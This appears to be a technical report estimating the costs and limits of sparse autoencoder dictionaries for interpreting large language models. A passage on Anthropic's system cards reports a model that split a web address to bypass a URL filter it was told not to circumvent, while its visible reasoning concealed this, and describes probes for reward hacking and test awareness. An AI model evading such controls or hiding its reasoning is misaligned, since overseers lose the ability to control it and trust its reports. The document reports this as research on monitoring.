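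Choosing latents by strength alone worked much worse than choosing them by estimated effect. With 200 latents kept per prompt on the Llama version of that task, the reduced model's predictions diverged from the original's by 1.32 on the paper's measure, compared with 0.85 when latents were chosen by estimated effect. If 1,000 prompts each contributed 200 different latents, labelling and evaluating them all would cost $4,700 instead of $4.5 million. However, keeping 200 latents per prompt recovered only 43% of the original performance on Llama and 55% on Gemma, so much of the behaviour remained unexplained.

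The Boltz-1 study filters by stability instead, judging only latents that recur in independently trained dictionaries. In a sample of 141 latents, the filter found 9 interpretable ones at $0.33 each, while judging all 141 found 17 at $1.69 each. The filter requires extra training runs, which cost more than it saved on this small sample. For the wide target, two more dense runs would cost $740,000. A similar tenfold cut in the number of latents judged would save about $2.2 million of the $2.5 million labelling bill, but would miss perhaps half of the interpretable latents.

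A lab can also wait to label latents until someone needs the labels. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025) released two SAEs for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 and databases of the text that most strongly activates each latent, because few independent researchers can run the model. A lab could store forty short examples for every latent in the wide target in only about 1.5 terabytes, delete the 32 petabytes of activations, and still label latents on request.

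Selective labelling depends on knowing which cases to examine. A latent for a behaviour that nobody thought to test would stay unlabelled, and finding such behaviours is one reason to build a large dictionary.

### Running dictionaries while the model is in use

Training and labelling happen once, but a monitor that reads the latents while the model is in use adds computation to every token. Running each dictionary's encoder takes 2dm FLOPs per token, compared with 65 billion for Kimi K2's forward pass.

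| Dictionaries in use | FLOPs per token | Relative to the model's forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| One basic dictionary | 1.9 billion | 3% |
| All 61 basic dictionaries | 115 billion | 1.8 times |
| One wide dictionary | 15 billion | 23% |
| All 183 wide dictionaries | 2.8 trillion | 42 times |

A dense training step takes about as much compute as six encoder passes, so running a basic set on 18 billion tokens in service takes as much compute as training it. A service that handles 100 billion tokens a day would process that many in under five hours.

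When the model is generating text, the delay could be smaller than an estimate based on FLOPs, because the GPUs spend most of their time reading weights. The basic encoders add 115 gigabytes to the model's roughly one terabyte, so with large enough batches the GPUs have about a tenth more to read. The wide encoders would add 2.8 terabytes, more than the model itself. Splitting each wide dictionary into 64 experts, as in a Switch SAE, would reduce the encoders' arithmetic from 42 times the model's to about two thirds of the model's, but would not reduce the memory they take up.

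Monitoring a chosen set of latents takes little compute with a JumpReLU SAE, because each latent has its own threshold and can be checked separately. Checking 1,000 of them takes 14 million FLOPs per token, about 0.02% of the model's forward pass. A TopK SAE would have to score every latent to find which ones rank in the top k.

Changing a latent's strength takes even less compute, since it only requires adding a multiple of one direction to the activation. Goodfire did this with Kimi K2 Thinking, strengthening and weakening latents while the model was reasoning.

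## Whether a cheaper dictionary is as good, and what it is useful for

A method that halves the cost of a dictionary is no bargain if it also loses half of the useful latents. The cost is easy to calculate, but quality is hard to measure because nobody has a list of the features a language model uses, so researchers rely on indirect tests.

### What SAEBench tests

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) collects eight such tests. Four have come up already: loss recovered, automated interpretability, sparse probing and feature absorption. The other four change or remove latents and check whether this has only the intended effect. RAVEL, for example, tests whether changing latents can make the model place Paris in Japan while it still completes "People in Paris speak" with "French".

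Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs and found that those with better reconstruction did not reliably do better on the other tests. Matryoshka SAEs were slightly worse at reconstruction but much better at separating concepts, and this advantage grew with dictionary size. In the extreme case, a dictionary with unlimited latents, one active at a time, could reconstruct every activation perfectly by storing it, without explaining anything.

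### Twelve dictionaries with the same score

chanind-goodfire measured how well probing can tell dictionaries apart. The experiment used twelve SAEs for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, all trained at the same low precision, with three dictionary sizes and four token budgets. The probing score averages 113 classification tasks, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a classifier trained on the raw activations scores 0.926.

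The second measure is each SAE's error on the large-activation tokens excluded from training, divided by its error on ordinary tokens. Each cell below gives the probing score, then this ratio.

| Latents | 114 million tokens | 227 million | 455 million | 909 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 0.7853; 8 | 0.7859; 15 | 0.7835; 33 | 0.7847; 147 |
| 131,072 | 0.7895; 20 | 0.7835; 40 | 0.7918; 51 | 0.7783; 568 |
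| 524,288 | 0.7775; 270 | 0.7800; 304 | 0.7747; 5,508 | 0.7812; 2,286 |

The twelve probing scores range from 0.7747 to 0.7918, a difference of 0.0171. The test could not detect differences smaller than 0.0284, so it could not distinguish any two of the scores. The largest error ratio is 690 times the smallest.

By the 12dmT formula, the dictionary in the bottom right corner took 128 times as much compute as the one in the top left, but its probing score was slightly lower. Matching a high-compute method on probing is therefore weak evidence that a low-compute method is as good, because an ordinary SAE with far fewer latents and training tokens matches it too. The same applies to DB-KSVD's competitive benchmark scores and to the SAEs that Ghosh and colleagues trained on 1% of the activations. A more informative comparison would be between a low-compute method and an ordinary SAE trained with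 the same compute, using a test on which larger dictionaries are known to do better.

The error ratios rise with both dictionary size and amount of training, so the cheapest dictionary did best on this measure. Low precision accounts for some of the rise, but the ratio also went from 2.8 to 17 in full precision when the dictionary grew from 32,768 to 131,072 latents. The ratios show that dictionaries with indistinguishable probing scores can differ greatly in other ways.

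### How big a difference has to be

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured the noise in the tests themselves by running most of SAEBench five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. A difference between two single runs was reliable only if it exceeded 0.008 for probing with five latents on the 113 tasks, 0.016 for automated interpretability, and 0.035 for an older probing test with one latent and five data sets. By this standard, the labelling scores that Ghosh and colleagues got with 5 million and 500 million tokens, 0.815 and 0.821, are too close to tell apart. These thresholds are also too low for comparing training methods, because two SAEs trained in the same way differ as well.

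Two of the tests failed more seriously. Targeted probe perturbation removes the latents for one concept and checks that classifiers for related concepts still work. Spurious correlation removal deletes the latents behind an unwanted association, such as one between gender and profession. When the tests removed 500 latents, both scores fell during training, which would mean training makes an SAE worse. Chanin advises against using either test.

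Chanin also trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the four designs, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the others, a different design scored best with each seed. This is a problem for researchers because the most precise measures are the ones that Karvonen and colleagues found to be a poor guide to everything else.

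### Two training runs find different latents

Comparing the latents directly doesn't avoid these problems, because two dictionaries trained with the same amount of compute don't contain the same latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same text in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. To decide which latents a pair shared, they applied the same strict rule that Ghosh and colleagues later used.

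Two dictionaries with 32,768 latents, trained in separate runs on an MLP in Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. Two with 131,072 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in one dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. The overlap rose with longer training but fell when the dictionary had more latents or more of them were active at once. ReLU SAEs were more consistent across runs than TopK SAEs.

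A cheap dictionary can differ from an expensive one without being worse, because a second expensive one would differ too. A single run also misses some latents that a person could understand. One unshared latent, for example, responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description predicted its activity well.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, argue that the unstable latents matter less than one might expect from their number. They trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 and used decoder directions alone to check how often each latent in one SAE had a close match in the others. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most latents recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none.

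They then measured how much removing latents harmed reconstruction and the model's predictions. They removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, because unstable latents are active less often, but removing the stable ones still did much more harm to both. Descriptions of unstable latents also mentioned word fragments more than three times as often as descriptions of stable ones.

As a group, the unstable latents occupied much the same subspace in every run. Different runs seem to divide this subspace along different axes, just as a plane can have many pairs of perpendicular axes. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the latents from several SAEs, kept the most reproducible ones and briefly trained the combined dictionary. It reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary SAE, but each SAE in the pool requires a full training run.

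Their test measures average effects, which could hide what matters most to someone looking for a rare behaviour. A latent active on one token in a million barely changes the average error, however important those tokens are. The dictionary was also an eighth the size of one in the basic target, and Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries are less consistent.

### Random directions also score well

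If the tests measure what an SAE has learned, an SAE that was prevented from learning should score badly on them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B, but kept either the encoder or the decoder fixed at random values.

Single-latent probing accuracy was 0.70 with a completely random decoder, the same as for a fully trained SAE, and 0.65 with a random encoder. When there are tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

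The random SAEs did clearly worse on other tests. They explained about 60% of the variance, against 85% for a trained SAE, and scored roughly 0.6 on RAVEL, against 0.72 to 0.74. Most of the near-ties in the paper come from a third version, in which each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. That version explained 79% of the variance, scored 0.88 on interpretability against the trained SAE's 0.90, and matched or beat the trained SAE on RAVEL.

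The third version is far from random, though. Because $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$, a latent can stay within the limit and still reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its starting point. Its encoder was also unconstrained. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

In their synthetic experiment, they built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed theoretically, in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, that SAEs generally can't recover all the true features unless those features are extremely sparse. A cheaper method could therefore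 miss most of the rare features and still reconstruct activations almost as well.

### Probes are better for known concepts

Another way to judge dictionaries is by whether they help with a practical task. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used them to detect harmful requests to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Some requests included jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They compared the dictionaries with a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates and learns the weights from labelled examples.

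The probe was nearly perfect, even on data sets and jailbreaks that it had not seen in training. No single SAE latent could fit even the training examples. A combination of about 20 could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new data. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse than one trained on the original activations, so the SAE had probably discarded some of the relevant information.

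Other comparisons have had similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers built on SAEs on 113 tasks, including versions with little data or wrong labels. These classifiers did not beat simple baselines. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a benchmark for controlling which language a model writes in, where directions computed from raw activations scored 84.5 and those computed from SAE latents scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap.

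Probes also need much less compute in total, because they don't require training a dictionary first. Running a probe takes as little compute as checking one chosen latent.

After these results, the DeepMind team made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority and speculated that the field had over-invested in them, but it didn't abandon them. SAEs had helped the team notice that its harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and a probe could have exploited those differences. Smith and colleagues also suggested that much cheaper SAEs might be worth having even at some loss of quality.

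Even so, the team released Gemma Scope 2 later that year. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* repeats that SAE research is a lower priority and presents the suite as a tool for other researchers. The two decisions are compatible, since a team can doubt that better SAEs will transform interpretability and still think existing ones are worth sharing.

### The case for discovery

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that most of the negative results come from testing SAEs on the wrong kind of task. When the task is to detect harmful requests, for example, someone has already named the concept. They say SAEs are more useful when the researcher is trying to discover the concept, such as which properties of a headline predict how many people click on it, or what a language model represents while it adds two numbers. A probe can't be used to answer such questions because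 training it requires labelled examples of the concept.

This also explains why SAEs do worse than probes at detection. An SAE computes its code from the activation, so the code can't contain more information about the token than the activation does. Making the code sparse discards some of that information, while a probe on the activation can use all of it.

The argument is plausible, but SAEs should also be compared with simpler methods when they are used for discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods did as well as SAEs at detecting misleading patterns and poor-quality data. Smith and colleagues found a formatting problem using SAEs, but think they could have found it without them, given more time.

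A dictionary that takes little compute to train may be good enough if its main use is discovery, because unstable and missing latents do little harm when a researcher can check each discovery separately. An unsuccessful search is harder to interpret, because the concept may be in the model but not in the dictionary. Such a dictionary may therefore be useless for ruling out an explanation of a behaviour, even if it is good enough for suggesting one.

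Checks also need more care when the dictionary is cheap. Suppose a researcher changes a token's code from z to z′ to see what a latent does. Replacing the activation y with the new reconstruction would also remove whatever the SAE failed to reproduce, and a worse SAE would cause more of this unrelated damage. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that avoids the problem by adding only the change:

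$$y'=y+D(z'-z).$$

### What Anthropic uses on its own models

Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with its models, show how one frontier lab uses these tools. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods used on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic trained an SAE on one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. The SAE's latents included "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", and Anthropic used gradients to estimate which latents affected the model's behaviour.

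Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 described a different approach. Anthropic trained probes for concerns it had chosen in advance, including dishonesty, awareness of being tested and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). It ran them on every transcript during most of post-training. Claude then sorted the transcripts with the highest scores, and staff read the most worrying ones.

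An AI investigator examined the suspicious transcripts more closely, mainly using a natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into a short written description. In one test, the model had been told not to access the internet directly, but it split a web address into pieces to get past a filter. In its visible reasoning, it mentioned only checking whether the network was reachable. The autoencoder's description of the activations was "string concatenation trick to bypass URL filter". Anthropic warns that these descriptions can be wrong, and that even an accurate one doesn't show that the model acted on the idea.

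Natural language autoencoders are an alternative to dictionaries for discovery, because they don't need a list of concepts in advance. They also don't require labelling millions of latents. But they have to write text for each activation, which takes much more computation than running an SAE's encoder. This may be why Anthropic used them only on selected transcripts. A latent is also easier to check than a written description, since a researcher can measure when the same latent is active across millions of tokens.

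Developers still train dictionaries, although Anthropic has changed its main tool. Alibaba's Qwen Team released a suite of dictionaries for its own open models in 2026, and Goodfire has trained some for Kimi K2 Thinking.

### One layer or all of them

For finding or steering features, Google DeepMind recommends residual-stream SAEs from the four layers where it trained more sizes, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth. Covering several depths helps because a researcher may not know in advance where a concept is clearest. For tracing circuits, it recommends transcoders at every layer, and suggests that narrow ones may be better for large models because the analysis itself takes a lot of compute.

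The table applies these recommendations to Kimi K2, using the earlier prices and dense training. "Basic" and "wide" refer to the numbers of latents and training tokens in those targets.

| Use | What it needs | Training | Collecting activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a known concept | A probe | Negligible | Labelled examples only |
| Discovering concepts or steering | One wide SAE | $2,000 | $5,100 |
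| The same at four depths | Four wide SAEs | $8,000 | $5,100 |
| Tracing circuits | 61 basic transcoders | $2,900 | $950 |
| Tracing circuits in more detail | 61 wide transcoders | $120,000 | $5,100 |

None of these uses requires SAEs on the attention or MLP outputs. For a single wide SAE, collecting the activations costs more than twice as much as training, so making training ten times cheaper would reduce the total only from $7,100 to $5,300. The same change would reduce the total for 61 wide transcoders from about $125,000 to $17,000. Faster training methods therefore matter most for detailed circuit tracing.

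## How far the savings go towards a complete dictionary

Detailed circuit tracing gains the most from faster training and is also the most affected by missing latents, because a circuit that runs through a missing feature has a gap in it. The near-complete target of a billion latents per layer is a guess at how many would fill nearly all such gaps, and the cost depends on that number at least as much as on the training method.

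### Rarer concepts need larger dictionaries

The best evidence on dictionary size comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model of early 2024. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the residual stream at its middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. To test coverage, they prompted the model with the names of specific things and took the five most active latents on the last token. Claude described each latent, and a human rater judged whether the description identified the right concept. Larger dictionaries covered more concepts, but even the largest had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list them all.

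They then compared coverage with word frequency for 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Common concepts almost always had a latent, and rare ones usually didn't. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents (those that fire at least once in 10 million tokens). The largest dictionary had about 12 million live latents, so a concept that appears once in 12 million tokens had about an even chance of having one. By the same rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to give a concept that appears once in a billion tokens the same chance.

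Templeton and colleagues also expect the training data to grow in proportion to the number of features, as the earlier cost estimates assume. Reaching concepts ten times rarer would then take 100 times the compute. A one-in-a-billion concept would appear about 1,000 times in the near-complete target's trillion tokens.

Dead latents increase the compute this requires. About 65% of the latents in the largest Sonnet dictionary were dead, so most of its training compute went into latents that did nothing. Gao and colleagues reduced the share to 7% in their 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4 by starting the encoder as a copy of the decoder and adding a loss term that reactivates dead latents. Their dictionary therefore had more live latents than the Sonnet one, despite being half as wide.

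A dictionary can represent a concept without having a separate latent for it. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" can together represent New York City. It is also unclear whether the threshold depends on the SAE's training data or the model's, because both were trained on similar mixtures of text. If the SAE's data matters most, a researcher could find rare concepts with little compute by training an SAE on text about them. A commenter on a forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, reports that an SAE trained only on chess data learned only chess latents. But this approach requires knowing which topics to look for.

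Larger dictionaries may also lose concepts. The post's author counted only 7 of 22 safety-related latents listed for the 1-million-latent dictionary that had a counterpart listed for the largest one. This evidence is weak because the published lists may not have been exhaustive.

Templeton and colleagues don't know how many features Sonnet has, but think it quite likely that they are orders of magnitude short of finding them all. They expect that getting all the features in all the layers would take "much more compute than the total compute needed to train the underlying models". They conclude that the field must find significantly more efficient algorithms, and suggest mixture-of-experts designs and SAEs that learn from less data.

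### Two guesses at the number of features

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many features a frontier model uses. Commenters on the forum post offered two rough estimates for a model the size of Llama 70B. One starts from evidence that the number of things a model can store grows with the square of its width, which gives 8,200², or about 67 million. The other assumes that the model stores 6 billion bits of memorised information at 12 bits per feature, which gives 500 million.

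For Kimi K2, squaring the width gives 51 million features. If memorised information grows with total parameters, the other method gives about 7.4 billion. The near-complete target's billion latents lie between these two estimates, which imply vastly different amounts of compute. At that target's 1,000 tokens per latent, dense training at every layer would take about 4.6 times Kimi K2's pretraining compute for 51 million latents and about 95,000 times for 7.4 billion. Both estimates are crude guesses, and one of the commenters doubts that scaling up SAEs would ever find all the features.

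### What GPT-4's scaling law implies

Gao and colleagues measured how reconstruction error falls as compute rises. For one layer of GPT-4, with the number of latents and tokens chosen to make the best use of each budget, they found

$$\text{error}=0.09+0.056\,C^{-0.084},$$

where C is the compute for training the dictionary as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The constant, 0.09, is the error that remains however large C becomes. The other term is the reducible error.

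The exponent is so small that ten times the compute lowers the reducible error by only 18%. Halving that error takes about 3,800 times the compute ($2^{1/0.084}$). The table starts from C = 10⁻⁵, about the largest compute budget in their plot. A faster algorithm has the same effect as more compute, so the left column also shows the equivalent speedup.

| Increase in compute | Reducible error | Total error |
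|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 23.7% |
| 6 times | 12.7% | 21.7% |
| 100 times | 10.0% | 19.0% |
| 10,000 times | 6.8% | 15.8% |
| 1 million times | 4.6% | 13.6% |

A 10,000-fold speedup cuts the reducible error by a factor of about 2.2. Even using as much compute to train one layer's dictionary as was used to pretrain GPT-4 would leave an error of 14.6%, if the law held that far beyond the data.

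This is too pessimistic as a measure of coverage. Gao and colleagues call the comparison "arguably unprincipled" because a wider dictionary can reach a lower error more easily, and because the latents matter more than the reconstructions. Rare concepts also have little effect on the average error, so a dictionary can gain many of them without lowering it much. By the rule from Sonnet, a 10,000-fold speedup allows 100 times as many latents and reaches concepts 100 times rarer.

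Tokens may not have to grow quite that fast. The number of tokens needed to train an SAE on GPT-4 until its error stopped falling grew roughly as the number of latents to the power 0.65. Scaling up the basic target's 3 billion tokens at this rate gives almost exactly a trillion tokens for a billion latents, which supports the near-complete target's figure. Gao and colleagues warn that the trend must break at some point, since each latent would otherwise have almost no data.

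### The error that remains

Gao and colleagues didn't initially expect a constant term, but adding one fitted their results substantially better. Its size is uncertain. They also fitted a law for SAEs trained until the error stopped falling, using the number of latents m and active latents k. With k = 100 it becomes

$$\text{error}\approx0.18+2.0\,m^{-0.21}.$$

The constant here is twice as large, and raising k to 512 lowers it only to 0.16. If Kimi K2 followed this law, the error would be about 35% with the basic target's dictionaries, 29% with the wide target's and 21% with a billion latents. The actual errors might be higher, because larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same error.

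An error of this size worsens the model's predictions. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their 16-million-latent dictionary, its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same dictionary scores 98.2% on loss recovered, a metric that many SAE papers use. That score overstates the dictionary's quality because the metric's baseline is setting the activations to zero, which makes predictions very poor.

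Part of the remaining error may be unstructured noise, which no dictionary could capture efficiently. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) divides the unexplained variance on Gemma 2 9B into three parts: features absent from the dictionary, error that a linear function of the activation can predict, and nonlinear error. Only the first is an obvious reason to add latents. Searching for a better code for each activation explained more variance but reduced the nonlinear error only slightly, so the iterative methods from signal processing probably wouldn't remove it.

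The GPT-4 law describes one layer, five sixths of the way through the model. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted the same kind of law at every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 844 of the Gemma Scope SAEs. The benefit of extra latents peaked near the depth that Gao and colleagues had studied and was smaller in the middle and final layers. Extrapolating from a single favourable layer would therefore underestimate the difficulty of building dictionaries for the whole model.

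Zaher and colleagues attribute much of the variation to curvature. If activations lie on a curved surface, a sum of a few fixed directions can only approximate the surface with flat pieces, which leaves a small error between each piece and the surface. They tested this on 150 synthetic surfaces. The number of dimensions mostly determined how quickly error fell as the dictionary grew, while curvature mostly determined the error that remained at the largest size. SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly. At six Gemma layers, ranking the layers by estimated remaining error gave the same order as ranking them by curvature, but six layers are too few to confirm the relationship, and the error might still vanish with enough latents.

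### Can curved features absorb unlimited latents?

Curved features could also use up latents that would otherwise cover rare concepts. Suppose a feature such as the day of the week lies on a circle of radius one. Four latents, pointing up, down, left and right, can reconstruct every point on it exactly. But a point halfway between two neighbouring latents needs both at a strength of 0.71, or 1.41 in total, while a latent aimed at that point needs only 1. An SAE that penalises total strength can therefore lower its loss by adding latents around the circle. If the SAE can activate only one latent at a time, extra latents also reduce the reconstruction error, from 18% with four to 5% with eight and 0.6% with 24.

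Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out when this becomes a serious problem. (A feature manifold is a feature that occupies a curve or surface instead of a single direction.) In their model, the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on a feature with n latents is proportional to $n^{-\beta}$. The SAE distributes its N latents so as to minimise the total loss. The number of features that get at least one latent then grows as

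$$N\ \text{ if }\alpha<\beta,\qquad N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}\ \text{ if }\beta<\alpha.$$

When β is small, extra latents on a common feature keep reducing the loss, so the SAE adds them there instead of learning rare features. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, going from the basic target's 131,072 latents to a billion would multiply the number of features found by about 520 instead of 7,600. In one simulation where only the most common feature was curved, a dictionary of 100 million latents found 3 million features.

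Whether this happens in practice depends on the shape of real features. Hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions gave β of about 0.05 and could absorb at least 10,000 latents. When the points also varied in distance from the centre, as they would if a feature could be weak or strong, the loss stopped falling after about two latents per dimension. Michaud and colleagues think the second case is more realistic and call it probably the strongest argument against the problem arising in practice. They also found few near-duplicate latents in a set of Gemma Scope dictionaries, whereas heavy crowding should have produced many.

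Their estimate of α is less helpful. They measured how quickly firing frequency falls with rank in two Gemma Scope dictionaries, found exponents of 0.57 and 0.74, and took these to suggest that α is about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their model the exponent is 1 + α, which would make α negative and put these dictionaries in the harmless case. Neither estimate is reliable, because latents may not correspond one-to-one to features.

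More recent evidence shows some waste. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* by Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs of five designs, trained on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The SAEs spread curved features over many more latents than the features' dimensions required. When the feature was the calendar year, some latents responded to the last digit and so fired every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. These dictionaries had expansion factors of only 8 and 16, so the experiment doesn't show that the number of latents per feature keeps growing as dictionaries get larger. Moderate duplication looks more likely than the extreme case in the simulation.

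### Does the relative cost grow with the model?

According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), it is unclear whether the relative cost of dictionary learning rises or falls as models grow. At the time, no one had publicly tried to decompose every set of activations in a model. The dictionary suites released since then show what particular dictionaries cost, but not how many latents a larger model needs.

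For dense models, the ratio derived earlier stays constant if latents grow in proportion to width. If they grow with the square of the width, as in the lower guess for Kimi K2, doubling the width doubles the expansion factor and quadruples the number of latents. If the dictionary's training tokens grow in proportion to its latents, the ratio then rises eightfold, unless the larger model also trains on more text. *Open Problems* suggests designing models that are easier to decompose, which would avoid spending compute on decomposition as well as training.

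### Which savings multiply

The compute needed to train a set of dictionaries is the number of dictionaries times the number of tokens times the arithmetic per token, so savings in different factors multiply. Training on a tenth of the tokens cuts compute by a factor of ten whatever the SAE's design, and so does training a tenth as many dictionaries.

Sparse kernels and smaller encoders both reduce the arithmetic per token. Their savings multiply almost exactly, because the kernels remove nearly all the work except scoring the latents, and the smaller encoders reduce the scoring. Low precision adds no further saving, because the cost estimates already assume it.

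The savings from different methods of reducing the scoring work overlap, because the methods all shrink the same term. On a wide-target dictionary, routing to one of 64 experts saves a factor of 62, and hashing alone saves a factor of about 3.4. Together they would save a factor of about 140, less than the product of about 210, for two reasons. There are only 16,384 latents to search inside an expert, which reduces the saving from hashing to a factor of 2.4, and neither method shrinks the router or the other sparse products. If scoring took no arithmetic, the saving beyond sparse kernels would be at most a factor of about 330 for the basic target and 2,600 for the wide one.

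Iterative methods for finding codes add nothing to the savings because they need more compute. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent review, running an algorithm for each activation does not scale to modern language models. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that dictionary learning with FISTA took about as long as SAE training up to 1,000 latents, but its running time rose steeply beyond 10,000. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) presents another iterative method, ConSDL, which takes more compute to train than an ordinary SAE or one based on matching pursuit. However, its latents are much more consistent between runs, which could reduce the need for repeated runs.

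### The combined savings

The low total in the table includes only the savings from sparse kernels and KronSAE's 40% cut in encoder arithmetic. The high total also includes sparse kernels, but has 64 experts in place of KronSAE. It adds the savings from training on a tenth of the tokens and from sharing each residual-stream dictionary between 2.7 layers on average, as Group-SAE did on Pythia-1B. It leaves out product keys and separable dictionaries because nobody has shown that they work on language-model activations.

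| Source of saving | Low | High: basic | High: wide | High: near-complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse kernels | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Low precision | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Less scoring | 1.7 | 50 | 62 | 64 |
| Fewer tokens | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Sharing between layers | 1 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| **Total** | **10** | **7,900** | **4,700** | **10,000** |

Layer sharing helps the wide target less because it applies only to the residual-stream dictionaries. Experts help the basic target less because the work that routing can't reduce is a larger share of the total in a small dictionary.

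Applied to the three targets, the totals give the following compute relative to Kimi K2's pretraining.

| Target | Dense training | With the low total | With the high total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.07% | 0.007% | 0.000009% |
| Wide | 9% | 0.9% | 0.002% |
| Near-complete | 1,700 times | 170 times | 17% |

The high figures are close to a best case. Nobody has combined all these methods, and the evidence for routing and layer sharing comes from models with widths of at most about 2,300. The quality losses from each method would also add up. Routing duplicates latents, layer sharing raises the reconstruction error, and a shared dictionary has to fit the features of several layers into the same number of latents.

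Running time would fall less than the amount of arithmetic. With 64 experts, scoring a token against a wide dictionary would take about 0.6 microseconds on an H100-class GPU. The remaining sparse products would take about 1.7 microseconds in the worst case, most of it spent reading memory. For the near-complete target, the optimiser's memory traffic alone would add about 60% to the running time, even with batches of 131,072 tokens.

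The tenfold cut in tokens matters most for the near-complete target, where it also has the weakest support. The evidence for it comes from Ghosh and colleagues, whose dictionaries had at most 65,536 latents and whose shorter budgets may not have saved any training steps. The Sonnet results suggest that a dictionary with a billion latents needs more data. With a tenth of the tokens, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would appear only about 100 times. Without the cut, the high estimate of the total saving falls to about 1,000-fold, and the near-complete target takes 1.7 times the pretraining compute.

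The number of features affects the compute needed even more. Assuming every saving in the high column, training enough latents for the lower guess of 51 million features would take about 0.05% of Kimi K2's pretraining compute. For the higher guess of 7.4 billion, it would take more than nine times the pretraining compute.

Layer sharing is the only one of these savings that also reduces the labelling work, but the near-complete target would still have 23 billion latents. Describing and scoring them all at 1.3 cents each would cost about $300 million, compared with about $720,000 for the training arithmetic.
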